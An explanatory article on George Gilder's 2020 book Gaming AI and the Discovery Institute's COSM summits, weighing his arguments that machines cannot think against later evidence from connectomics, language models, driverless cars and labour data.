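# George Gilder's Gaming AI and the COSM technology summits

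## Gilder, the book and the conferences

*Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* is a short book by George Gilder, an American writer on economics and technology. It was published in October 2020 by Discovery Institute Press, the publishing arm of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that Gilder helped to found. Gilder argues that computers cannot have minds and never will. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, is impossible. COSM is a technology conference that Gilder designed for the institute. It began in 2019, and machine minds have been a recurring subject there.

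### Gilder and the Discovery Institute

Gilder, born in 1939, became known for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defense of supply-side economics, which relies on lower taxes and private enterprise for growth. The book appeared in the early months of the Reagan administration and sold more than a million copies. By the end of the decade he was writing about technology. *Microcosm* (1989) told the story of the microchip and of Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who still closes the COSM meetings. *Telecosm* (2000) covered fiber optics, and *Life After Google* (2018) forecast that blockchains, the kind of shared ledger bitcoin runs on, would displace Google's centralized data business.

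Gilder has had one striking success as a forecaster. Fourmilab's *Books by Gilder, George*, a page of reviews, quotes the 1994 edition of his *Life After Television*, in which he predicted that the most common personal computer of the next decade would be "a digital cellular phone with an IP address". In speeches of the time he added that it would recognize speech, navigate streets and collect its owner's mail. He was describing a smartphone fairly accurately, thirteen years before the iPhone. *The Silicon Eye* (2005) was less successful as a forecast. Its subtitle described a company that aimed to make all current computers, cameras and cell phones obsolete, but the company's image sensor never got into phones.

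Gilder was arguing against machine minds before he wrote *Gaming AI*. In an interview about *Life After Google* for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he said that a machine takeover is impossible in principle. This is a much stronger claim than saying AGI is a long way off, and *Gaming AI* is his attempt to support it.

Gilder founded the Discovery Institute in 1991 with Bruce Chapman, his college roommate. In an October 2025 press release, the institute described its mission as advancing "a culture of purpose, creativity, and innovation", with programs in fields including economics, education, bioethics and AI. Outsiders know it mainly as the leading think tank of the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show the work of an intelligent designer and that unguided evolution cannot explain them. Gilder has written many articles supporting intelligent design.

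*Creationism on the Blockchain*, David Gerard's hostile review of *Life After Google*, quotes the Wedge document, a leaked strategy paper from the institute. The document states the aim "to reverse the stifling dominance of the materialist worldview" and replace it with a science in keeping with Christian belief. Gerard describes his own politics as roughly the polar opposite of Gilder's, but the words he quotes are the institute's. They help explain why a group best known for disputing Darwin should care about computers. In both disputes it opposes materialism, the view that nothing exists but matter and what matter does, and Gilder calls the belief that a brain is a kind of computer the "materialist superstition". The publisher, the promoter and the conference host of *Gaming AI* therefore all had a stake in its conclusion, though this has no bearing on whether Gilder's arguments are sound.

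The institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence handles its work on AI. Its director is Robert J. Marks, a professor of computer engineering who wrote *Non-Computable You* and holds that human creativity is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it. The center does not treat whether people are machines as an open question. It sponsors a news and opinion site, Mind Matters, whose fundraising appeal at the end of 2020 said the center's purpose was to help individuals and society "to realize that we are not machines".

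### The Singularity

Gilder's stated target is the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and go on improving themselves. Its best-known prophet, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expects people to merge with their machines by 2045. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in Kurzweil's case the function is the rate of progress. Kurzweil claims a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves exponentially, so that people who expect progress to continue at today's pace will always underestimate the future, and the Singularity is both inevitable and near. He uses the name as a metaphor for change too fast for unaided people to follow, since an exponential curve is finite at every date and never actually breaks down.

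AGI and the Singularity are separate ideas. A machine could match people at every intellectual task without setting off runaway improvement, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Gilder conflates the two. In Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?*, an interview with Marks about the book, Gilder described the Singularity of "my friend Ray Kurzweil" as the point where machines outperform human minds at everything and people become unnecessary. The conflation does little harm to his argument. If no machine can think, and if general intelligence requires thinking, then there is no AGI and the Singularity never starts. Both premises need support, and Gilder gives the second much less attention than the first.

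### The book

Apple Books lists *Gaming AI* at 56 pages, released October 19, 2020; booksellers list the paperback at 64 pages. The institute also offered the book as a free download. Through the autumn of 2020, Mind Matters ran a long series of articles on it and several podcasts in which Marks interviewed Gilder. A 73-minute recording, Mind Matters' *George Gilder*, covers the same topics, from wartime code-breaking to protein folding. Gilder's wording below comes from the articles, which quote the book with page numbers, and from a review by a Ukrainian philosophy student, Kadykalo (2021), in *Artifical Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*.

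The story opens at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking center of the Second World War. Alan Turing's team there built the "bombes", special-purpose machines that broke the German Enigma cipher. Colossus, an electronic computer with over a thousand vacuum tubes, came later and attacked the High Command's messages. Both Kadykalo and Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020) credit Colossus to Turing, but Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed it. Gilder suggests that the code-breaking machines may have done more to turn the war than the atom bomb, and he traces the ambition of later AI researchers to that early success.

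The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's at Bletchley, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965, and Gilder quotes its most famous paragraph. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human beings far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it.

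Readers now often take the passage as a warning because of that last condition, but Good was at least as eager as he was worried. He wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", a line Roanoke College includes on its page of quotations from the paper. The first step of his argument is hard to fault once the definition is accepted: a machine better than people at every intellectual task is better at designing machines. The explosion also requires each generation to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Gilder objects before either step, denying that anything could ever satisfy the definition.

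After Good, the story turns to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whom Kadykalo quotes from the book: "I think a man is a machine of a very complex sort". Shannon thought that an electronic copy of the chess champion Bobby Fischer's nerve cells would play chess like Fischer. Programs later beat the best human players at chess, and in 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a champion at Go, an ancient Asian board game with far more possible positions than chess. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Programs also won at poker and the video game StarCraft II, and DeepMind moved on to predicting how proteins fold. Gilder accepts these results but disputes what they show about minds. He calls Go "an inexorable symbol of the futility of AI" as a model of intelligence, because the players of a board game never have to connect its pieces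 with anything outside the game.

Gilder criticizes the people who drew the larger conclusion, including Kurzweil and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus*, Harari foresaw technology taking over so much human work that people would have little left to pursue but pleasure and eternal life. The physicist Max Tegmark has warned that a cleverer species tends to keep less clever ones as pets or eat them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* imagined the whole internet growing into a single global mind called the "One Machine", with every screen serving as an eye. Kurzweil and Kelly look forward to what Tegmark fears, but Gilder can criticize them together because both sides assume that a machine can have a mind.

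The book's thesis is that when Silicon Valley's theorists push their case as far as a Singularity, "they defy the most crucial findings of twentieth-century mathematics and computer ..." (quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines*, 2020). Gilder means Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Turing's work on what computers cannot do and Shannon's theory of information. He also draws on an older source, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of how signs get their meaning. Mats Larsson, who reviewed the book for Investing by the Books in July 2021 (*Gilder, George*), admired how much Gilder had packed into so small a book but warned that a layman would find it hard going. He left open whether Gilder was right.

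On page 50 Gilder sets out six assumptions that, in his view, believers in the Singularity share, mostly without noticing. Kadykalo lists all of them:

- Modeling: a computer can model a brain deterministically, with nothing left to chance.
- Big data: a larger dataset is always better, and the returns never diminish.
- Binary reality: the symbols in a computer connect reliably with the things they stand for, as if a map never departed from its territory.
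- Ergodicity: in the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Locality: what people do reflects only the physical forces acting directly on them.
- Digital time: time is objective and advances in discrete steps.

The wording is substantially Gilder's, and he uses "ergodicity" in his own sense, to mean that the same causes always have the same effects. Mathematicians call a process ergodic when its average over time equals its average over all its possible states. Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* (2020) explains the binary reality and ergodicity assumptions. Mind Matters' *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* (2020) explains locality and digital time, and ends by remarking that fewer people seemed to be taking the Singularity seriously, which was a reasonable view in 2020. The list works as an argument only if advocates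 of AGI need all six assumptions, which Gilder asserts more than he shows.

The second half of the subtitle, about jobs, is more optimistic. By Kadykalo's account, Gilder expects AI to take over routine and mechanical work under human control, help with creative work and open up new occupations. He fears harm from the belief in machine minds. The publisher's description of Gilder's *Gaming AI* (2020) calls faith in the Singularity "a serious threat to real progress", because an industry that depends on human minds would be working to make them obsolete. In the last pages, Gilder returns to the brain as the best analog computer there is and concludes that "AI poses no threat to it whatsoever". Gilder (2026) was still skeptical in *Freedom and the Future*, a book review for the *Claremont Review of Books*, where he wrote of "fashionable prophesies" of artificial superintelligence.

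### COSM

The conference is a year older than the book. Its name comes from Gilder's book titles and coinages, which COSM's *Virtual Ticket* page for 2019 traces from the microcosm of the chip through the telecosm of broadband to the "cryptocosm" of *Life After Google*. Discovery Institute's *Peter Thiel, Steve Forbes to Headline COSM Technology Summit* (2019), released in July, announced the first meeting for October 23 to 25 in Bellevue, Washington. A later release, Discovery Institute's *United States CTO, Michael Kratsios, Joins Lineup of COSM Technology Summit Speakers* (2019), named the institute as convener and Gilder as chairman. After the meeting, Gilder wrote on the COSM website that the Westin hotel in Bellevue stood "across the water and an ideological gulf from downtown Seattle".

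The investor Peter Thiel opened that first program, which set the pattern for later ones. Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, spoke on the state of AI, and the head of AT&T Labs spoke on 5G networks. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, discussed gold and money with a former director of the US Mint. Kratsios, the federal government's chief technology officer, appeared on the last day. The program also included William Dembski, a philosopher who had just joined the institute's board, and Gale Pooley, a new fellow there who measures prices in hours of work. In his invitation to the 2022 meeting, Gilder (2022) promised "hundreds of investors, researchers, technologists, and tech executives".

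COSM seems to have held no conference in 2020. The series began in 2019, so the 2025 meeting would have been the seventh if there had been one every year, but the institute called it the sixth annual one. Seattle24x7, a local technology site, lists a meeting in November 2021, and COSM keeps an archive of its November 2022 meeting at the Bellevue Hyatt, so the missing year is almost certainly 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

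In 2025 COSM left the Seattle area for the first time and moved to the Hilton in Scottsdale, Arizona. Steven Buri, the institute's president, said that he and his colleagues wanted a place that reflected where growth and technology were happening. The announcement cited new chip factories in the state from Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 2026 meeting was also in Scottsdale, at the Westin Kierland, from November 18 to 20.

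In 2019 a virtual ticket to 14 COSM sessions cost $499, and people who came in person could save 25 percent by booking early. For 2026 COSM advertised $700 off for early registration, so the full price must have been well above that. The rest of the backing comes from sponsors. The 2026 sponsors were mostly private individuals, along with the Billy Rose Foundation and a firm called Kelly Advisory. Others paid for or hosted particular events. COSM's *2026 Agenda* lists Smead Capital Management, whose chief executive, Cole Smead, chaired the 2025 conference, as a supporter of the keynote dinner, and Phoenix's economic development council and tourism office as supporters of a reception.

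Most of that agenda covered chip manufacturing, the economy, robots, Chinese technology, water supplies and medical devices, rather than whether machines can think. A few sessions were directly about minds. One, on whether human creativity is replaceable, had the same title as Marks's book, and all four panelists, including Marks, were from the institute. Another paired a neuroscientist, Gaurav Suri, with a fellow of the institute to discuss what makes a mind. The organizers do invite opponents. Past keynote speakers include Kurzweil, and the 2026 program had a session with Josh Achiam, until recently the chief futurist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

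## Brains, data and an unpredictable world

Five of Gilder's six assumptions concern brains, data and the physical world. The other, binary reality, is about meaning and raises different problems. A favorable review of *Gaming AI* from the Independent Institute, a California think tank, summarizes his argument that no silicon mind is possible unless all six are true, but says "the nail is rarely driven home". On these five, Gilder is fairly often right that the assumption is false, but he is much less convincing when he argues that AGI depends on it.

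### Modeling a brain

Gilder words the modeling assumption as "A computer can deterministically model a brain." Some of his objections concern hardware. Nearly all computers follow a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which keeps memory separate from the processor. Data has to travel between the two, so a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Linking many machines makes it worse, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of machines. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A brain avoids most of this traffic because the connections that store what it has learned also do the processing.

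The bottleneck is still a real problem. A chip running a large language model often spends longer fetching the model's numbers from memory than multiplying them. Engineers reduce the delay by stacking memory beside the processor and reusing each number as often as possible once it arrives. But the bottleneck only makes computing slower and more expensive. Since it doesn't make any computation impossible, it can't show that a machine mind is impossible.

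The energy argument has the same weakness, and Gilder's numbers are also off. According to Kadykalo, Gilder's book compares the 12 to 14 watts used by a human Go player with the "gigawatt clouds" of Google's data centers, and concludes that the brain is a billion times more efficient. DeepMind used far less than a gigawatt. Its 2016 paper on AlphaGo describes a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power lots of it*, reported an estimate by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University that AlphaGo drew 300 kilowatts. This is about 23,000 times what a brain uses, but less than a three-thousandth of a gigawatt. AlphaGo Zero, the much stronger successor, played on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips. Going by Google's published figures for its first generation of such chips, that machine would have drawn less than a kilowatt, under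 a hundred times a brain's power.

Gilder could fairly answer that playing takes much less energy than learning to play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself before it beat AlphaGo. A brain running at 13 watts uses about 2,300 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, and in that time it learns to talk, walk and cook as well as play Go. A 300-kilowatt machine uses that much in under eight hours. People do learn with far less energy than machines, and companies are now building gigawatt-scale AI data centers, though each serves a great many users at once. Even if the gap were really a billionfold, a machine mind might be ruinously expensive but would still be possible.

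### The zettabyte

In The Christian Post's interview *One human brain is as complex as the entire global internet*, Gilder called a comparison between the brain and the internet the key insight of *Gaming AI*. He said that a map of all the connections in one human brain, its connectome, would take a zettabyte of data (10²¹ bytes), as would a map of the whole internet. He recalled getting the figure for the brain from a book on connectomes.

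It is possible to check this against a real piece of brain. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Google, published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimeter of human cortex. Their microscope images took up 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, a millionth of a zettabyte) and contained about 150 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.3 million cubic millimeters. Scaling up gives:

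- Images: 1.4 petabytes × 1.3 million ≈ 1.8 million petabytes, or 1.8 zettabytes.
- Synapses: 150 million × 1.3 million ≈ 195 trillion.

So a zettabyte is about right for the pictures. A map of the connections needs far less, because once someone has traced the wiring, they can discard the pictures and keep only a table of which neuron connects to which. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated the size of that table. Each synapse needs 14 bytes: five to identify each of the two neurons and two to identify each of the two terminals. For 195 trillion synapses, that comes to about 2.7 petabytes. Even this is probably too high, since the white matter that fills much of the brain has few synapses. Nowinski's own estimates run from 0.21 to 29 petabytes, depending on how many neurons and synapses a brain has. Gilder's figure is more than thirty thousand times even the highest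 of these.

The internet's zettabyte measures a year's traffic, so it isn't a map of the network's connections either. The network company Cisco announced a "zettabyte era" in 2016, when annual internet traffic passed that mark. Gilder is therefore comparing the data in photographs of a brain with a year of internet traffic.

Nobody is close to having a human connectome. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with the method used on the fruit fly would take 17 million years, though he thinks X-ray techniques could cut this to a few years or less.

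### From wiring to behavior

Gilder's best argument about modeling the brain is that a complete map of its connections, or connectome, might not help much. He counted one animal with a fully mapped nervous system, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections. (At least one other had been mapped by then, the larva of a sea squirt.) According to Mind Matters, Anthony Stretton, who had studied worm nerves for four decades, told Gilder that the connectome had not shown him how the worm's brain works, and that in many ways he "'knew' more about the nematode brain when I started than I do now". The Independent Institute's reviewer says this is because a wiring diagram leaves out how strong each connection is, when the neurons fire, and which chemicals are changing their behavior at the time.

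Stretton was only partly joking, and the missing information is still a problem. Evidence since 2020 has nonetheless weakened Gilder's case. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a map of the male's whole central nervous system followed in 2026. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons. These recordings supply some of the information that Stretton's map lacked.

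Researchers have also begun to derive behavior from wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) describes the most developed example in vision, a model called flyvis. Its builders took 64 types of cell from the fly's visual system and connected them according to the connectome, which left 734 numbers that the connectome did not supply. They set those numbers by training the model to estimate how the visible scene is moving, a task flies have to perform, and never showed it recordings from real neurons. The trained models still predicted what many of the real cell types respond to, a result that Stretton's remark would not lead one to expect.

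*FlyHack* makes more cautious claims about what such a model explains. It compares flyvis with other kinds of network, but these also differ in their feedback loops, time constants and training, so a better score cannot be attributed to the wiring alone. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a more basic problem. Two reconstructions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading can differ about as much as two flies do, and such differences are enough to break trained models of the circuit.

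Other work uses the whole map. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) controls the movement of a fly's body with a network that has the fly's wiring. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the fly's connections fixed and trains one number for each, producing a network that can do sums such as 38 + 45. The result shows that the fly's wiring makes a usable learning network, but since flies presumably don't do sums, we learn rather little about what the fly does with that wiring.

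*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), which tests claims about wiring against physiology that wiring maps don't record, cites a well-known 2004 result that bears on how exact a copy would have to be. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small crustacean nerve circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. This partly supports Gilder, because researchers can't infer the settings from the behavior. But it also means that a model that gets the details wrong may still reproduce the behavior.

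The word "deterministically" matters less than Gilder suggests, because a modeler can add random numbers if brains are noisy. The larger problem for his argument is that AGI doesn't require a model of a brain. DeepMind did not copy a Go player's neurons, and no one builds language models from a connectome. The Independent Institute's reviewer, who likes the book, recognizes that if minds are the product of material forces, AGI is possible in principle, whatever the engineering problems. Gilder denies that minds are the product of material forces, and facts about bottlenecks or zettabytes can't settle that question.

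### Big data

Kadykalo gives the second assumption as "The bigger the dataset, the better. No diminishing returns to big data." Gilder objects that data are always about the past. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he writes that a machine's interpretation is "always of a rearview mirror", built from slightly wrong measurements whose errors multiply.

The economist Gary Smith makes a better case for Gilder. Random data contain patterns, and a computer that searches enough data will find them. Smith's examples include predicting stock prices from Google searches for the word "debt", and an unborn baby's sex from how much breakfast cereal the mother eats. More data is worse here because it produces more false patterns. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 of 1,000 meaningless predictors will look significant, and about 500 of 10,000.

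But here, more data means more things measured about the same cases. Adding cases has the opposite effect, because a coincidence among a hundred mothers is unlikely to persist among a million. Machine learning researchers also keep back part of their data and test the finished model on it. This catches many false patterns, but not those that were real last year and have since stopped holding.

The people who build language models had measured diminishing returns before Gilder's book came out. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a 2020 paper in which OpenAI's researchers showed that larger models predict text better but need more training data. According to the paper's power law, when data is the limiting factor, a model's average error in predicting the next word is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095, so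 each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about a fifth. The industry knew that returns diminished this steeply when it spent its billions, and an advocate of AGI can accept this and need only believe that the gains are worth the money.

Gilder returned to the subject in 2026, citing a test designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of small visual puzzles, each with a new rule to work out from a few examples. Gilder notes that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero. He was right that bigger models and more text wouldn't be enough to solve the puzzles, but his evidence was eighteen months out of date when he published it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the test, and 87.5 percent when allowed far more computing. OpenAI achieved this largely by training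 the model to reason at length before answering.

### Ergodicity

Gilder uses "ergodicity" to mean that "the same inputs always produce the same outputs", which is determinism. In mathematics, ergodicity is a separate property, and a process can have either one without the other. Coin tossing is unpredictable but ergodic, because one coin tossed a million times gives heads about half the time, as do a million coins tossed once. A light switch that nobody touches is perfectly predictable but not ergodic. If half the switches in a town are on, the average across the town is one half, but any single switch is always on or always off.

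Real ergodicity would have given Gilder a more interesting objection. Take a bet, of a kind that the physicist Ole Peters has made well known, in which a fair coin multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails:

- Average factor per round: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.
- Typical growth factor per round: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

The players' average wealth grows 5 percent a round, but the typical player loses 5 percent. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, but a few lucky players hold nearly all of the money. A player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Anyone who studied a large crowd for one round would recommend the bet, but anyone who took the advice and kept playing would almost certainly go broke. *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics* (Kirstein, 2015) argues that mainstream economics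 rests on this confusion between a crowd's average and one player's results over time, as a tacit assumption that hardly anyone teaches. An AI system trained to maximize average winnings would make the same mistake, but one trained to maximize long-run growth would turn the bet down and would be no harder to program.

Learning systems do not assume the determinism that Gilder describes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them at random, so the same question often gets different answers. Poker is a clearer example, because the deck is shuffled and the opponents' cards are hidden. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, and in 2019 its successor, Pluribus, won at six-player tables. Both programs varied their play in identical situations by design,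 because a player who always bets the same way with the same hand is easy to read.

Gilder himself gave a counterexample, in which a computer succeeds even though the same inputs don't produce the same outputs. In Mind Matters' *Faster Computers Lead to More Wealth, Right?* (2020), Robert J. Marks told him that beating the stock market with AI would require ergodicity, and that a friend used to ask people who claimed to have done it what car they drove. Gilder answered that a computer working with probabilities can trade "very successfully", and cited the investment fund Renaissance, which he said grew by about 40 percent a year for 20 years. He considers such trading a form of front running and would like it banned.

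Learning systems do need stability, meaning that the situations they encounter in use must resemble the ones they trained on and occur in roughly the same proportions. Poker meets this condition because its rules never change. Roads meet it much less well, which makes Gilder's example of the driverless car a fair test. As Kadykalo reports it, the car cannot rely on yesterday's map because today there may be fog, ice or an animal in the road.

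By early 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving about 400,000 paid driverless rides a week in half a dozen American metropolitan areas. The company's own comparison, covering 127 million miles, found about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The cars constantly check their detailed maps against cameras, radar and lasers. But when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at intersections and the company suspended service. Each car could handle one dead signal, but Waymo had not prepared them for hundreds at once. Waymo still drives only in areas it has chosen and mapped, which the industry calls Level 4. Mind Matters predicted in 2020 that progress would come at that level, and that Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere, would keep seeming close without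 arriving. Both predictions have held up so far.

### Locality and digital time

The locality assumption, as Mind Matters quotes it, is that the actions of human agents "reflect only immediate physical forces impinging directly on them". Gilder objects that people respond to what they remember or imagine, and to distant events. Mind Matters gives the example of the passengers of Flight 93, who fought their hijackers on September 11, 2001 because of what they thought would happen if they didn't.

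Someone who thinks the mind is physical can accept all of this. A memory of a distant event is a present trace in the brain, and that trace can cause an arm to move. Game programs work in a similar way. AlphaGo Zero picks a promising move, works out the resulting board, picks a likely reply, and continues until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined. It estimates the chance of winning from there and uses that estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led to the position. In training, it did this 1,600 times per move and then favored the moves it had explored most. Its choice depends on hundreds of positions that are not on the board, but electrical currents in the computer carry out every step of the calculation.

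A fallback argument appeals to quantum entanglement, which Gilder emphasizes in the book. Two entangled particles show matched behavior at any distance, so locality fails in a sense. But nobody can use entanglement to send a message, and there is no good evidence that thinking relies on it. Even if it did, engineers already build machines that use entanglement too.

Digital time is the assumption that "Time is objective and measured by discrete increments", in step with a computer's clock. Gilder thinks real time may be continuous, with infinitely fine gradations. Even if it is, discrete samples can capture a continuous signal without loss. Gilder's hero Claude Shannon proved this sampling theorem in a 1949 paper. If a signal contains no frequency above *B* cycles per second, then samples taken more than 2*B* times per second determine it completely, including everything between the samples.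 A compact disc uses 44,100 samples per second because people hear nothing above about 20,000 cycles per second. The theorem also applies to space, and Nowinski uses it to calculate that imaging chemical synapses, which have gaps of 20 to 40 nanometers, requires a resolution of 10 nanometers.

The sampling theorem assumes perfect samples and a strict upper limit on frequency, and brain signals meet neither condition. But a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and laboratories routinely record neurons 30,000 times a second. Finer detail is soon lost in noise. Small errors could still build up until a digital copy of someone's brain behaved differently from the original, but a machine can be intelligent without being a faithful copy of anyone. If continuous time did matter, engineers could build an analog machine. Carver Mead, whom Gilder has admired for decades, pioneered analog chips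 that imitate nerve cells.

### Narrow machines and jobs

In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, an interview from the time of the book, Marks said that people had stopped talking about AGI. Gilder said this was because "all computers are ultimately application specific". He explained that a person gives each computer a defined task in a defined set of symbols. He added that AI posed no threat to human minds "or even jobs for that matter".

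Calling computers application specific was fair for the AI he had been writing about, since the Go program AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus could each play only their own game. It was an odd claim to make about all computers, because his book opens with Turing, who conceived of a single machine that could run any program. It was also badly timed. A few months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples, with no retraining. By late 2026 one model can write and repair software for hours, prove new theorems, translate contracts and describe photographs. The claim still holds if all of this counts as one application, predicting or producing text, but that definition is broad enough to make a person who writes emails for a living application specific too.

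Gilder's forecast about jobs has held up better, though not as well as he claimed. By 2023 he had refined it, saying in Mind Matters' *Gilder* that machines will take the physical jobs most people dislike and that the result will be "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers". Fewer workers is hard to reconcile with no threat to jobs, unless the displaced workers become the entrepreneurs.

The early signs of damage came from office work, not the manual work that Gilder expected people to be glad to lose. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced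 workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Other causes may explain part of the drop, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

AI has also created work, most visibly for the builders and electricians who put up its data centers. But few young programmers will become electricians, and these jobs will dwindle when construction stops. AI has probably put some people out of work, which Gilder said it would not do, but it has not caused mass unemployment in the six years since his book.

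## Meaning, logic and creativity

Gilder wants to show that no computer could think, however powerful it became. Slow memory chips and foggy roads don't show this, because they could make a machine mind expensive or unreliable but not impossible. His three arguments are that the symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer, that logic makes every computer depend on a mind outside it, and that a machine following rules can't create anything new.

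### Meaning

Gilder uses the argument about meaning to challenge the binary reality assumption, which holds that symbols are reliably linked to their objects. He thinks such links exist only where a mind makes them.

He takes this from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign involves three things: the sign, its object, and an "interpretant" that relates them. Mind Matters gives the example of someone who sees a carton of eggs and thinks "12". The numeral isn't the eggs and doesn't resemble them, so something has to connect the two.

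Gilder's own example is Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Physically, he writes, they are only arranging small smooth stones. The strategy and the stakes depend on the players' interpretation, and without an interpretant, "There is no winning or losing. There is no game." AlphaGo calculated winning moves, but Mind Matters adds that it did not know it was playing. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

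1. A sign means something only if an interpretant connects it with its object.
2. A computer processes signs and contains no interpretant.
3. So the signs in a computer mean nothing to the computer.
4. Thinking requires meaning, so a computer cannot think.

Gilder's argument depends on the claim that a computer contains no interpretant. He takes an interpretant to be a conscious person, but Peirce meant the effect that a sign produces, which is often just another sign. In a manuscript of about 1907, Peirce used the example of an officer ordering soldiers to ground arms to conclude that an interpretant need not be mental. In a 1908 letter to the philosopher Victoria Welby, he defined it as an effect "upon a person", but explained that he had added those words as "a sop to Cerberus" because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. AlphaGo seems to have interpretants in this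 broader sense, because a position on the board produces an estimate of who is winning, and the estimate helps to produce a move.

Peirce did not predict AGI, though. In the same manuscript he noted that people think of a thermostat's "automatic regulation" as the opposite of the action of signs. His 1887 paper "Logical Machines" discussed two devices, built by William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand, that drew conclusions from premises when someone pressed the keys. Peirce was willing to call them reasoning machines, but he listed two limitations of every machine. It has no initiative and "cannot find its own problems", and it can do only what its maker designed it to do. He thought a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper has no such fixed limit on what it can do. In 1936 Turing described a machine that had, in effect, a pencil and plenty of paper and could run any program, which removed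 the second limitation, at least in theory. People still object that machines lack initiative, but Gilder's objection is different, and Peirce did not consider the lack of initiative a defect, since people want a machine to do their business and not its own.

Gilder would have done better to use the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument (1980), which doesn't depend on a definition of an interpretant. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes in response, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does nothing more than this, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

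The usual answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Searle in the room plays the part of the processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say he would then be running a second system that understands Chinese. They add that his being unaware of it proves little, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

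The systems reply shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out that the room understands something, so the question isn't settled.

 

Searle would also have been an awkward ally for Gilder. He thought that brains are machines and produce minds through ordinary biology. He rejected the idea that a program alone could produce a mind, but he allowed that an artificial machine with the right causal powers might think.

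Since Gilder wrote, researchers have looked inside trained networks to see what their symbols connect with. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on written lists of moves from Othello, another game of black and white pieces. The model never saw a board, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

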